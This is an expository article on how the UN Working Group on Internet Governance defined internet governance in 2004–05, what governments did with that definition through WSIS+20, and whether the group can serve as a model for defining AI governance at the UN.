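# The UN Working Group on Internet Governance (2004–05) as a model for defining AI governance

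## Why did the UN set up a group to define internet governance, and how did it work?

Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General of the United Nations, appointed the 40-member Working Group on Internet Governance (WGIG) in November 2004 to work out what "internet governance" meant and what to do about it. Governments had asked him to set up the group after arguing for most of a year without agreeing on who should run the internet or what running it involved. Its members were officials, business people, engineers, academics and campaigners. They met four times in and around Geneva and finished their report in June 2005. Five months later, at a summit in Tunis, governments adopted the group's definition and took up its proposal for a discussion forum, which became the Internet Governance Forum (IGF).

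Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #79 Wgig+20 Glancing Backward and Looking Forward* (2025) records a June 2025 reunion of the group's former members, where the academic Wolfgang Kleinwächter said that the old confusion was reappearing around "AI governance". He advised going back to what the group had produced.

### ICANN and the root zone file

Computers on the internet find each other by number, and the domain name system turns names people can remember into those numbers. Since 1998 the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private non-profit body in California, has coordinated that system. The Clinton administration wanted the system coordinated outside the usual intergovernmental organisations because it believed a new kind of body would do the work more efficiently.

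The root zone file is the master list of the internet's top-level domains (endings such as .com, .uk or .jp), with pointers to the servers that hold the records for each. In 2003, changes to the file needed the approval of the United States Department of Commerce and of no other government, so a country needed US approval to move its own national domain to a new operator. The *Report of the Working Group on Internet Governance* (2005) lists this arrangement first among its priority problems and attributes it to "historical reasons".

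The objection was largely one of principle. Markus Kummer, the Swiss diplomat who later ran the group's secretariat, told a UN meeting in 2004 that there was a perceived problem, whether or not it was real. His chapter in *The Working Group on Internet Governance*, Drake's (2016) collection of members' recollections, is the fullest account of these years. In the same book, the Cuban official Juan Fernández González describes how resentment grew among developing countries. A paper for their summit in Havana in 2000 included a complaint that they had no representation in ICANN. They also resented connection costs, since internet providers outside the United States believed they paid more than American ones for the same international connections. Fernández González thought these costs were more likely to cause a political fight, and found it paradoxical that the fight was about the root zone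 instead.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, also had a rivalry with ICANN. In 1997 the ITU had signed a memorandum with other bodies on managing domain names, but the US government rejected the memorandum and the job went to ICANN. According to Kleinwächter, many ITU staff and some member states never accepted that outcome.

### The deadlock in Geneva

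The quarrel peaked at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit held in two phases, in Geneva in December 2003 and Tunis in November 2005. The summit was meant to bring the benefits of information technology to poorer countries, and the General Assembly resolution that convened it did not mention the internet. Ministers at regional meetings in the Dominican Republic and Beirut put internet governance on the agenda early in 2003. That July, delegates at a preparatory meeting in Paris added a working group on the subject at the last moment.

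Few of the diplomats knew the subject. Kleinwächter has given two accounts of the working group's first night session. In 2015 he wrote that Paul Wilson, the head of the Asia-Pacific address registry, explained internet addresses to the room, and that this "did not really clarify the issue". In his 2025 account, an ambassador asked what an IP address was and thanked Wilson warmly for the explanation. The differences are a reason for caution about relying on such recollections, but in both accounts the delegates knew little about the subject.

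By the autumn the draft text contained five mutually exclusive proposals. One camp, which included the United States, thought the existing arrangements worked and that critics should first show what was broken. The other, mostly developing countries, wanted a mechanism between governments, preferably within the UN, and saw the matter as one of national sovereignty. Delegates who disagreed about who should govern the internet often also meant different things by governance. Some meant only the management of names, addresses and protocols (the narrow definition), while others also included public policy on the use of the internet, from free expression to e-commerce (the broad definition).

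Switzerland mediated, with Kummer in the chair. On 5 December, five days before the summit, the delegates argued until the UN closed the building at midnight, and Kummer left feeling that they were further apart than when they started. The next day, they agreed to ask the Secretary-General to set up a working group outside the summit's own process. This gave one side the UN framework it wanted. It also suited those who wanted business and civil society to take part, because the summit's rules excluded both. Under those rules, Kummer had to send ICANN's president, Paul Twomey, out of the room that week at the request of some governments.

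The governments gave the group until 2005 to make "proposals for action, as appropriate", and set it three tasks:

- develop a working definition of internet governance, meaning one good enough for negotiations to proceed on;
- identify the public policy issues that belong to it;
- develop a common understanding of the roles of governments, international organisations, business and civil society.

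Fiona Alexander, who negotiated for the United States, recalled that these were simply the three main disagreements, rewritten as terms of reference.

### Choosing forty people

The group took nearly a year to set up. *The Working Group on Internet Governance (WGIG)*, by APC, a network of civil society organisations, calls the process "quite slow". Part of the delay was deliberate. Achim Steiner, who had run a commission on large dams that included both business people and protesters, had advised Kummer to take his time choosing members and to avoid surprises. In June 2004 China, India, Brazil, Iran and others tried to put the group under the control of the summit's preparatory committee and open it to any government that wanted to join. They failed, and the group only had to give the committee a preliminary report.

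Kummer had hoped for 15 to 20 members. The UN's five regional groups of governments each insisted on at least four places, so he gave governments 20 places and added 20 for everyone else. Governments sent in names, the International Chamber of Commerce supplied most of the business candidates, and civil society organisations compiled their own list after long consultation. The secretariat then put together a balanced slate, which Annan approved. Raúl Echeberría, who headed the Latin American address registry and became a member, calls the final selection a "black box", though he thought the result well balanced.

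In the annex to the final report stand the chair, Nitin Desai, an Indian economist and veteran organiser of UN summits, and 39 other people. The annex has job titles but no sector labels. Sorting the 39 by title, and by the place where they worked or the country they represented, gives this:

| Region | Government and public bodies | Companies and business associations | Universities, civil society, internet bodies, consultants | Total |
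|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Asia and Middle East | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Europe | 5 | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| North America | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 18 | 5 | 16 | 39 |

The count is slightly short of the even 20–20 split that Drake gives, and some people fit two columns (Alejandro Pisanty of Mexico was both a university director and vice-chairman of ICANN's board). The last column is also mixed, and few members came from business itself. The more important gap is the zero for government officials in the North America row. The group had no US government official, although the dispute was about the US government's powers and any change would have needed its consent. Just before the report came out, the US government said it had no intention of giving up control of the root zone file, as CircleID's *Working Group on Internet Governance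 Releases Report* noted at the time.

All members served in a personal capacity and on an equal footing, so in principle a regulator had no more say than a campaigner and neither spoke for an employer. In practice, officials' seats were less personal, because a seat could pass from one government to another. David Hendon of the British trade ministry explains that European Union governments proposed filling their places by rotation, from the countries holding the current and next presidencies and from the European Commission. Hendon took over from a Dutch colleague.

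### How the group worked

This arrangement is called "multistakeholder", meaning that governments, business, civil society and technical experts take part together, whereas a "multilateral" process is between governments. The Internet Governance Caucus (2005), which spoke for civil society groups at the summit, insisted on a "fundamental difference" between the two. Kummer writes that people in internet circles rarely used the word "multistakeholder" before the WGIG.

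Most of what outsiders know about the group's discussions comes from participants, who are judging their own work. Kummer ran the secretariat and Drake was a member. ICANN and the Internet Society helped fund Drake's 2016 collection, and ICANN had also helped fund the group itself. Documents from the time confirm the dates, papers and working rules. The claim that members learned to listen to one another rests only on their own accounts, though these come from people who otherwise disagreed sharply, including representatives of the Cuban government and the business lobby.

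At the working group's first meeting, in November 2004, delegations from outside the group wanted to sit in on everything. Members, particularly those from governments, objected that they could not speak freely before an audience. The group agreed to alternate closed sessions with sessions that observers could watch in silence. It also held separate consultations alongside every meeting, where anyone could speak. Under the Chatham House Rule, members could repeat what they heard in the group's own sessions but not reveal who had said it. The secretariat published 773 papers on its website over the life of the group and arranged webcasts and live captions, which were new at the UN. Open proceedings took up half of the five-day meeting in February 2005 and left members little time for drafting.

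WGIG began with an inventory of 46 policy issues, although some members had wanted to start with the definition and others with principles. Members used a template to describe who currently dealt with each issue and how well, and the definition was to emerge as they worked. WGIG's *Preliminary Report of the Working Group on Internet Governance* (2005) explains that a "working definition" need not be perfect or permanent. It also describes the group as "not a negotiating body", whose job was to prepare the ground for governments.

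Kummer had sought $2 million and raised just over half of that, too little to hire researchers, so the members wrote the papers themselves. He came to see this as an advantage because nobody could attribute the papers to the secretariat. However, an issue could drop off the agenda if no member had the time or knowledge to write about it. By February there were 21 papers, each with a notice that it did not necessarily represent a consensus. Seven governments and more than 40 other parties sent comments. At the third meeting, in April, members discussed whether existing arrangements were adequate, and a small team took on the chapter defining internet governance.

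The secretariat brought a 65-page draft to the group's last meeting, held in June at the Château de Bossey outside Geneva. On the first day, members concluded that no minister would read it. They kept it as a Background Report, which could include every opinion because nobody had to agree to it, and split into teams to write a report of about 20 pages that everyone would have to accept. Fernández González told the 2025 reunion that combining all the material into one agreed text would have been impossible.

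The late Frank March, a New Zealand official on loan to the secretariat, did much of the drafting. At the reunion, Avri Doria, a technical expert in the group, said that March wrote while people were talking and read the text back to them. When they told him it was not what they had meant, he changed it and read it again. Jovan Kurbalija, another member, said that people at the time felt that someone had taken care of their input even when the group did not accept it. He complained that contributions to many consultations today vanish into a "Bermuda Triangle".

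The hardest subject was oversight, specifically who, if anyone, should take over the US government's role. Desai gave the drafting to Fernández González and Hendon, apparently because their views were so far apart that a text both could accept would probably be acceptable to the rest. They dealt with the easy items first, then secured agreement on a few principles, including that no single government should have a pre-eminent role. After that they worked in rounds. Members proposed the models they preferred, those with similar models merged them, and the whole team reviewed the results. After several rounds, four models remained that could not be reduced further, and the report presented them side by side. The civil society caucus had asked for something close to this in February, when it urged the group to document unresolved controversies rather than omit issues because of them.

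Desai defended offering several models on tactical grounds. If the group had offered only one, he wrote, everyone who disliked it might have rejected the rest of the report as well. The members agreed the text at about half past one in the morning on 18 June, and nobody recorded a dissent. But on the question that had deadlocked Geneva, they had agreed only on how to set out their differences.

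## What did the definition say, and what did governments do with it?

The group defined internet governance in a single sentence, which settled what the term covers but left open who should be in charge. At Tunis, governments kept the sentence almost word for word and postponed that question.

### The sentence and its parts

The WGIG's report describes internet governance as governments, business and civil society making and applying common rules, in a broad sense of the word, for how the internet develops and how people use it. The Working Group on Internet Governance's *Background Report* (2005) explains the exact terms, and members explained them again at a public meeting in Geneva on 18 July 2005. The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) posted live captions of that afternoon's session.

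The definition begins with "development and application", so it covers both making rules and carrying them out. The groups that do this are "Governments, the private sector and civil society, in their respective roles". Members admitted that the definition did not logically need to name the three groups, but thought naming them was politically useful. In their explanation they wrote "and/or" where the definition has "and", so internet governance includes rules made by one group alone, such as a treaty between governments or a contract between companies.

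"In their respective roles" is the vaguest phrase in the definition. Kleinwächter has recalled trying to add "on equal footing", but those words are not in the definition. The WGIG used them elsewhere, for its own members and for the discussion forum it proposed. For internet governance, it listed partly overlapping roles for governments, the private sector and civil society. All three lists include developing best practices, but only the governments' list includes oversight and treaty-making. Willy Jensen, a Norwegian official in the WGIG, told the July meeting that nobody disputed that everyone should be involved, but that this did not mean everyone should play the same role in every issue.

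The definition named governments, the private sector and civil society, but did not list engineers and academics as a separate group. The report praises their contribution in a separate paragraph. Echeberría said it was hard to tell whether organisations like his Internet address registry belonged to civil society or the private sector.

Under the definition, these groups develop and apply "shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures, and programmes". According to the Background Report, an arrangement is shared if the parties recognise that it exists and applies to them, even if a single party imposed it. The US government's control of the root zone file could therefore count as internet governance.

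The list closely follows the political science of international regimes, the arrangements through which states cooperate without a world government. In 1982 the American political scientist Stephen Krasner defined regimes as the "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures" that bring the expectations of states and other participants together in some field of international relations. The WGIG's list uses his four terms in the same order, and the Background Report explains them in similar terms. For example, Krasner described norms as standards of behaviour defined by rights and obligations, and the report describes them in nearly the same way. The group included business and civil society as well as states, and added a fifth term, "programmes".

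Programmes are activities that affect the internet without setting rules, such as collecting information or giving technical help to poorer countries. Drake had used the word in a definition he proposed to the group. At the July meeting he gave changes to the root zone file as an example, since they are tasks that a particular body carries out. He added that only programmes with large enough effects would qualify, though the definition sets no threshold.

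### Five criteria and eleven alternatives

Members had agreed on five criteria for a definition:

- **Adequate:** it should be good enough for discussion to continue. They pointed out that diplomats use the term "global governance" without an agreed definition.
- **Generalisable:** it should cover every kind of arrangement, from treaties to private contracts and informal customs.
- **Descriptive:** it should state what internet governance is, not what it ought to be.
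- **Concise:** it should not grow with each member's additions. Drake was pleased that the result had fewer than ten commas.
- **Process-oriented:** it should describe the steering and stay neutral about who steers.

The Background Report reprints eleven rival definitions, and several fail these tests. Syria defined governance as exercised "primarily by States acting as national sovereigns", which settles who governs. José Alexandre Bicalho, a Brazilian member, required a "democratic, multilateral and transparent process", which describes only good governance. Don MacLean, another member, proposed a four-part text that ended with the summit's development goals. The German company Siemens proposed a short, broad definition, but it listed "issues" and omitted what anyone does about them.

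The descriptive criterion was probably the hardest to accept. Governments had already declared in Geneva that internet management should be multilateral, transparent and democratic, and Drake said that members' early discussions also drifted towards what governance should be. The members used the Geneva principles to judge existing arrangements but kept them out of the definition, so a secretive or undemocratic arrangement still counts as internet governance. People who disagree about its merits can at least agree on what they are discussing.

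The WGIG chose the broad option over the narrow one by ending its definition with what shapes "the evolution and use of the Internet". Two paragraphs later, it explained that internet governance is more than the names and addresses handled by ICANN. This met little resistance by then, since none of the eleven rival definitions was limited to names and addresses either.

Drake thought the narrow view had made the quarrel worse. During the 1990s many internet specialists had come to equate internet governance with ICANN's work, while other people heard "governance" as "government". Together, the two misunderstandings made any discussion of internet governance sound like a proposal for governments to take over ICANN. The second misunderstanding was hard to correct. Kummer had to tell the July meeting that the UN's Spanish translation of the report had confused governance with government.

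The broad option was also problematic because so many things shape how the internet is used. Members debated whether to include competition policy and telecommunications liberalisation. Drake said they left these out because such policies affect the internet without being aimed at it. This test is sensible, but the definition does not include it.

### Four clusters of issues

To make the definition usable, the group sorted the policy issues it had collected into four clusters:

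- **Infrastructure and critical resources**, which existing organisations already handle. An example is the cost of international connections.
- **Use of the internet**, where it was unclear what kind of global cooperation was needed. There was no agreed definition of spam, for instance, and no worldwide arrangement against it.
- **Issues much wider than the internet**, for which other organisations are responsible. An example is intellectual property, where the World Intellectual Property Organization and the World Trade Organization were already negotiating.
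- **Development**, such as training people in poorer countries to take part in internet policy.

The WGIG picked 13 priority issues from these clusters and made recommendations on most of them. The clusters supported the case for a new forum by showing which problems already had an institution to deal with them and which did not.

Some clusters worked better than others. Drake called the third "kind of a throwaway category". He said its issues would become increasingly important, but the group had no recommendations on e-commerce, trade or intellectual property. Members were deeply divided over intellectual property, and other bodies were already negotiating on it. Karen Banks, a civil society member who presented the development cluster, said many of its issues were subject only to soft mechanisms such as guidelines, which made it hard to find a basis for governing them.

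Boris Engelson, a freelance journalist, raised a more basic objection from the floor. He said everyone in the room assumed that ICANN was the internet's de facto government, when it was really Google. He wanted to discuss whether Google classified information fairly and whether its plan to put 20 million books online was legitimate. The definition is broad enough to include such questions, but none of the 13 priorities was about search engines.

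### Four models for oversight

The definition was deliberately neutral about who governs, so it could not settle who should take over the US government's role. It is compatible with all four models the group proposed. The models differ mainly in how much power governments would have and what would happen to ICANN, including its Governmental Advisory Committee, through which governments advise ICANN's board.

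| Model | Who would lead | Role of business and civil society | What would happen to ICANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A Global Internet Council of governments, anchored in the UN | Advisers | It would answer to the council, which would take over the US role and replace the advisory committee |
| 2 | No new oversight body; the new forum would coordinate | Full and equal part in the forum | It would continue, perhaps with a stronger advisory committee |
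| 3 | An International Internet Council, led by governments | Advisers | It would have a host-country agreement, and the advisory committee might become redundant |
| 4 | A Global Internet Policy Council, led by governments, with a separate forum for discussion | Observers in the council, equals in the forum | It would become a "World ICANN" led by the private sector and linked to the UN, with an oversight committee chosen by the council |

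Outsiders gave their first reactions in the morning session on 18 July, according to captions posted by the Working Group on Internet Governance (2005). Desai compared himself to a marriage broker with four equally beautiful brides, and insisted that every model would change the status quo. John Mathiason, speaking for a group of academics called the Internet Governance Project, replied that they would choose "none of the above". In their view, choosing Model 2 amounted to saying that things were fine, and the other three would set up powerful bodies before anyone had agreed what these should do. They preferred a framework convention, a treaty that fixes general principles first, as governments had done for climate change.

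Echeberría objected to that reading of Model 2, which he said also required improvements. Alejandro Pisanty, who had helped propose the model, admitted that the group had not properly worked out what "oversight" meant, more for lack of time than for lack of consensus. The group had defined governance but not oversight, which was central to the main dispute. Some people used "oversight" to mean only the US government's check on changes to the root zone file, while others meant something much wider.

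### Objections from governments and business

The definition met little opposition. Australia asked whether it should separate national from international arrangements, and whether "programmes" belonged in it. Drake answered that the group had been thinking of international arrangements but that the wording worked for both. Marilyn Cade, who spoke for ITAA, an information technology trade association with more than 500 members, supported the definition but wanted more thought about work at the national level. The civil society caucus, India and Norway welcomed it too. Such wide support was a good sign for a working definition, although agreeing to it was easy because it committed nobody to any change.

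The proposed forum was more controversial. Cade said existing organisations should first do better, and that a new body would compete with them for money and staff. Japan's Internet Governance Task Force worried about the cost. Australia wondered whether a periodic conference would be enough and whether to limit the forum's lifespan. The Brazilian delegate hoped for a forum that could write "binding agreements", and dismissed ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee as "pure fiction". MacLean explained that afternoon that the group had proposed a weaker forum, which could conduct studies and make proposals but would take no decisions.

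On oversight, India said that including other countries in decisions about the root zone could not "be put off indefinitely". Britain, speaking for the European Union, proposed as a compromise a "new cooperation model" that would give all governments a say on matters of principle, keep them out of daily operations and leave existing institutions in place.

### The compromise at Tunis

Governments still disagreed widely when they reached Tunis. According to the World Summit on the Information Society's *Final Report of Subcommittee A*, negotiators met in seven full sessions between 13 and 15 November 2005, just before the summit opened. The chair, Pakistan's ambassador Masood Khan, had nine proposals from delegations and regional groups for the most contested section alone.

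Paragraph 34 of the World Summit on the Information Society's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005) contains the WGIG's definition with one change. Governments replaced the opening "Internet governance is" with "A working definition of Internet governance is". They also kept the broad option, in a paragraph similar to the group's own.

The next paragraph, paragraph 35, bears on the meaning of "respective roles". It states that policy authority on public issues related to the internet is "the sovereign right of States". It gives the private sector an important role in "the technical and economic fields" and civil society one "especially at community level". Governments took this division from their 2003 Geneva declaration instead of using the longer lists in the WGIG's report, which include taking part in policy processes among civil society's tasks. Paragraph 35 therefore supports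 reading the definition as giving governments primacy rather than making the three groups equals.

Governments adopted none of the four oversight models. The chapter on internet governance does not mention ICANN or the United States, and it acknowledges that existing arrangements "have worked effectively". It addresses one old grievance by stating that countries should not be involved in decisions about another country's top-level domain. Governments replaced the group's principle that no single government should be pre-eminent with a statement that all governments should have "an equal role and responsibility".

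Negotiators deferred the rest under the name "enhanced cooperation". Paragraph 69 describes this as a way for governments, "on an equal footing", to carry out their roles in international internet policy, but not in day-to-day technical matters. Kleinwächter had wanted that phrase to cover all three groups, but the Tunis text uses it for governments in relation to one another. The UN Secretary-General was to start the process by the end of March 2006, and the relevant organisations were to report on it every year. The Tunis Agenda does not specify which organisations these were, whether a new body would be needed or how to judge whether cooperation had been enhanced. Enhanced cooperation could be seen as a first step by supporters of an intergovernmental council and as a promise to hold talks by supporters of ICANN.

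The proposal for a forum did better. Governments asked the Secretary-General to convene the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) by the middle of 2006 and accepted Greece's offer to host the first meeting in Athens. The forum's twelve-item mandate allows it to discuss public policy, including policy on the critical resources at the centre of the dispute. It can also bring together bodies that deal with different parts of the subject, help developing countries take part, identify emerging issues and, "where appropriate, make recommendations".

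Governments made the forum weaker than the one the WGIG had proposed. The group wanted it to propose action on issues nobody else was dealing with, but under the Tunis mandate it can only discuss them. The group had also wanted all participants to be on an equal footing, but governments instead described the forum as "multilateral, multi-stakeholder, democratic and transparent". Under paragraph 77, the forum has no oversight function, does not replace existing institutions and cannot produce binding results. The Secretary-General was to examine within five years whether the forum should continue, which partly met Australia's idea of a limited lifespan.

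### Reaffirmation in December 2025

Governments reviewed these arrangements again at the end of 2025, in the summit's twenty-year review (WSIS+20). The review produced UN General Assembly resolution 80/173, *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). Its heading dates the adoption to 17 December 2025. ITU's *WSIS+20 Review* confirms the date and records that governments adopted the resolution by consensus. The UN issued the printed text two days later, which may explain why some sources give other dates.

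Paragraph 88 reaffirms the working definition, including the phrase "in their respective roles". Just over 15 per cent of the world's population used the internet when governments first adopted the definition, and 74 per cent did by the time of the review. Governments could have tried to update the wording, but they left it unchanged.

Enhanced cooperation also survived, but it is still unresolved. The General Assembly reaffirmed that internet governance should follow the Geneva and Tunis texts. It recalled the working group it had requested in 2015 to recommend how to put enhanced cooperation into practice, but endorsed no recommendations from the group. The original dispute over the root zone had ended elsewhere in 2016, when the United States gave up its role under a plan that ICANN coordinated.

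The main change in 2025 was to the IGF, which until then had depended on temporary mandates. More than 170 national, regional and youth forums had formed around it. The resolution makes the IGF "a permanent forum of the United Nations", with a secretariat in the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. Governments asked it to report its results to other UN bodies and to set up a dialogue among governments in which all other stakeholders could participate, but they did not give it power to make decisions. They also left its funding unsettled, and invited the Secretary-General to propose a sustainable source before the end of the Assembly's session in September 2026.

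## Who proposes the WGIG as a model for AI, and what have UN bodies on AI done?

Most of the people who propose the WGIG as a model for AI were members of it. Wolfgang Kleinwächter made the clearest proposal in a written statement dated 23 April 2026. It was one of more than 1,500 contributions to the UN's consultation on its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new annual meeting of governments, companies and other groups. Kleinwächter reprinted the statement in CircleID's *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN*.

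### Kleinwächter's three elements

Kleinwächter argued that "AI governance" has no agreed definition and that people who use the term mean different things by it. Internet governance was in a similar state before the WGIG, he wrote, so it would make sense to work towards a definition again. He took three elements from the 2005 definition and applied them to AI:

- AI governance has to be multistakeholder, because no single group can manage the future of AI. If one group tried to dictate terms, he warned, the result could be "subordination, exploitation and political tyranny".
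- It should follow a philosophy of sharing. For AI he took this to mean openness, including open-source software and open data, along with transparency, accountability and policy made from the bottom up.
- It needs a holistic approach, covering political, legal, economic, cultural, ethical and social questions as well as technical ones.

Kleinwächter's holistic element is the same as the WGIG's broad option, and it applies easily to AI. The other two elements, multistakeholder and shared, change meaning when applied to AI. The WGIG's definition covered rules that one party imposed on others, so it would count the terms an AI company sets for its customers as AI governance, although those terms are neither multistakeholder nor shared by Kleinwächter's standard. His elements describe how people ought to govern AI, whereas the WGIG tried to keep such judgements out of its definition.

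His position has also shifted. At the June 2025 reunion, which Digital Watch recorded, he called the definition "really universal" and wondered how AI governance differed from internet governance in the broad sense. Ten months later he accepted that AI is riskier and more autonomous than the internet, and wrote that the old wheel "has to be enhanced and improved".

He left it to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed in February 2026, to propose a "comprehensive definition", and did not ask for a new WGIG. He therefore recommended the content of the WGIG's definition but not the mixed group of officials and outsiders that had written it. His only institutional request was that the panel and the committee that plans the IGF each appoint a liaison to the other, since nearly half the sessions at the 2025 IGF had dealt with AI.

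### Drake's call and the other veterans

At the reunion, Bertrand de la Chapelle, who runs the Internet and Jurisdiction Policy Network, asked whether a new WGIG should work out the future of the IGF. Kleinwächter thought it should, but in the last minutes William Drake proposed a group that would instead examine how internet, data, AI and digital governance relate to one another. Drake complained of "an enormous amount of conceptual gunk", which he blamed for ideas such as renaming the IGF.

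Drake did not say who should convene this group or who should sit on it. He also did not ask the UN to define AI governance separately. He was worried about several overlapping terms, and defining AI governance alone might not help much if nobody knew where it stopped and data governance began.

Markus Kummer said that internet governance covers anything related to the use and abuse of the internet, and that AI applications rely on the internet. On that view, the 2005 definition already covers much of AI governance, but not AI that works without a connection, such as a weapon that selects targets offline.

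Other members recommended the group's working methods. Juan Fernández González thought that its practice of reducing disagreements to a few basic options would suit current disputes, such as those over data governance. Jovan Kurbalija wanted people who contribute to consultations on AI to get some response, as he felt contributors did in 2005. A UN body could adopt either suggestion without defining AI governance.

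The people proposing the WGIG as a model form a small circle. A month before the reunion, Drake had moderated a webinar on the same theme with Kummer, Kleinwächter, Avri Doria and Vittorio Bertola, all of whom also spoke at the reunion. The webinar announcement, in ISOC LIVE's *Understanding Internet Governance* (2025), was more cautious than some of the speeches. It acknowledged that commitment to the WGIG's understanding of internet governance since 2005 had not been "uniform or deep", and asked whether a similar exercise would produce the same results today.

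### Lessons from the summit as a whole

Some people outside this circle look to WSIS as a whole instead. *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar, 2026) draws lessons from WSIS for the Dialogue without mentioning the WGIG. Pielemeier and Hickok work for the Global Network Initiative, which brings technology companies together with human rights groups, and Kakkar is at a research centre in Delhi.

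They think WSIS was right to involve many kinds of participants, to link digital policy to development and to treat affordability, skills and local content as part of access, along with cables. They also approve of its avoiding a global treaty and central control of technical standards. In their view, its main failure was that discussion led to few tangible results and nobody had to account for that. They want the AI Dialogue to build on the IGF's national and regional forums, to seek commitments and to track whether participants keep them.

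These lessons are sensible but hard to combine, because a process without central rules has few ways to hold anyone accountable. The article is also generous to the summit, which it calls the first global process to formally embrace a multistakeholder approach. Kummer told the reunion that the summit's Geneva phase was far less open than the Tunis one, and he and other members credit the WGIG with much of the change.

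### Was the WGIG a template for the UN's advisory body on AI?

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General set up the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI). According to the United Nations, it had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from over 2,000 nominations. They came from governments, business, civil society and academia, and served in a personal capacity. Like the WGIG, it relied on donors and consulted widely, but these similarities don't show that the UN copied the earlier group.

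*Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN AI Advisory Body's final report of September 2024, does not mention the WGIG or the Tunis Agenda, either in its main text or in the terms of reference in Annex B. The Secretary-General wanted analysis and recommendations on the international governance of AI, possibly including detailed plans for a new agency. The terms of reference did not require a definition, but they did require the body to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives" and to avoid duplicating the work of existing forums.

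The members looked elsewhere for precedents. Their models for a scientific panel were the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN committee on atomic radiation and similar bodies for biodiversity and Antarctica. They drew other lessons from international arrangements for civil aviation, money laundering, financial stability, nuclear energy and particle physics. They compared AI with the internet once, saying they would like AI development to resemble the internet's original vision of a distributed but connected infrastructure. They treated the IGF as one of several places to discuss AI, alongside events run by the ITU and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency.

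HLAB-AI is indirectly linked to the WGIG through people and earlier UN initiatives. It originated in the Secretary-General's 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, which followed up his High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation of 2018–19. Kurbalija, the panel's executive director, told the reunion that he had used the post to argue for "IGF Plus", a stronger version of the forum, and for discussing enhanced cooperation there. Issues the WGIG had left unresolved therefore reached the panel, but Kurbalija did not say that anyone had modelled the panel on the WGIG. The resemblance alone is weak evidence that anyone did, because Secretaries-General often appoint mixed groups of this kind.

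Two other speakers at the reunion saw more of a break than a continuation. Jimson Olufuye of the Africa ICT Alliance recalled that the UN's working group on enhanced cooperation had ended in January 2018 without agreement because it expected complete consensus. He thought the Secretary-General had created the digital cooperation panel that July because of that failure. Alejandro Pisanty was harsher about the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that took up some of HLAB-AI's proposals. The UN seemed to him to have designed that process to make it much harder for people like the WGIG's members to influence decisions already made by the Secretary-General's office and a few governments.

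### What HLAB-AI did without a definition

HLAB-AI's members called AI "an amorphous term" and, in a footnote to their report, used a definition of an AI system from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The members did not define "AI governance" anywhere in the report.

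Instead they looked for gaps in existing arrangements. They found that seven countries belonged to all seven of the international AI initiatives they examined outside the UN, while 118 belonged to none. They also found that the initiatives were poorly coordinated and that promises were weakly followed up. They therefore made seven recommendations, including a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a fund and a small AI office at the UN. They could make this case without a definition, since few people would deny that a country outside every initiative lacks a voice.

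The missing definition matters more in their survey of the UN's own rules. They counted 27 UN-related instruments in particular fields that might apply to AI, 23 of them binding, and 29 documents specifically about AI, all non-binding. Whether the UN already has binding AI governance depends on whether those 27 instruments count as AI governance. The WGIG faced a similar problem with intellectual property and trade.

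The members wrote that "fairness", "safety" and "transparency" have no agreed definitions in AI standards, and that computer scientists and social scientists often interpret the same concept differently. They left the work on definitions to later bodies. They proposed a standards exchange, which would keep a register of definitions for measuring and evaluating AI systems, and suggested that the policy dialogue could discuss the terms used in AI governance.

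HLAB-AI also presented disagreement differently from the WGIG. Its report represents a "majority consensus", and no member had to endorse every point. This allowed 39 people to issue one set of recommendations, but readers cannot tell which points divided them or what the minority wanted. For example, the members advised against creating an international AI agency for the time being and listed functions it might eventually have, rather than offering competing models as the WGIG had done on oversight. They did summarise outside comments by type of contributor, including a request from some organisations for a new body with "muscle and teeth".

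### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

In the Global Digital Compact, adopted in September 2024, governments agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, both of which HLAB-AI had recommended. They also recognised the IGF as the main multistakeholder platform for internet governance, so AI and internet governance kept separate forums. In August 2025, a General Assembly resolution set the terms of reference for the panel and the dialogue, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

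The panel is to assemble evidence, and the Dialogue is to discuss policy. The WGIG did some of both. The table compares the WGIG with the two expert bodies on AI.

| | WGIG, 2004–05 | HLAB-AI, 2023–24 | Scientific Panel, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate to define its subject | Yes | No | No |
| Members | 40 | 39 | 40 |
| Selection | The Secretary-General approved a slate based on names from governments, business and civil society | The Secretary-General chose from governments' nominations and a public call | The General Assembly voted on the 40 names |
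| Capacity | Personal | Personal | Personal |
| Place of governments | About half the seats | One of four sources of members, with no fixed share | No seats for governments, which approve the members and receive the findings |
| Disagreement | Four models of oversight side by side, and a separate report for all opinions | One set of recommendations by "majority consensus" | HLAB-AI had suggested separating scientific consensus from questions needing more research |
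| What followed | Governments adopted the definition and created the IGF | Governments created the panel and the Dialogue | The panel presented its first findings to the Dialogue |

The WGIG and the Scientific Panel are similar in size, and members of both serve in a personal capacity, but governments have different roles in them. In the WGIG, officials helped write the definition that governments later adopted. The United Nations describes the Scientific Panel's members as independent of any government, company or institution. That should make their findings more scientifically credible, but it also means that no government would have helped draft any definition they proposed. Governments did have a say in who joined the panel, and the United States voted against the list of members, although two of them work at American universities.

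Commentators tend to compare the panel with other scientific bodies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, drew on experience with climate change and biodiversity to argue that such bodies have to balance scientific independence against political legitimacy. The WGIG is of little help with that problem because it was never meant to be a scientific body.

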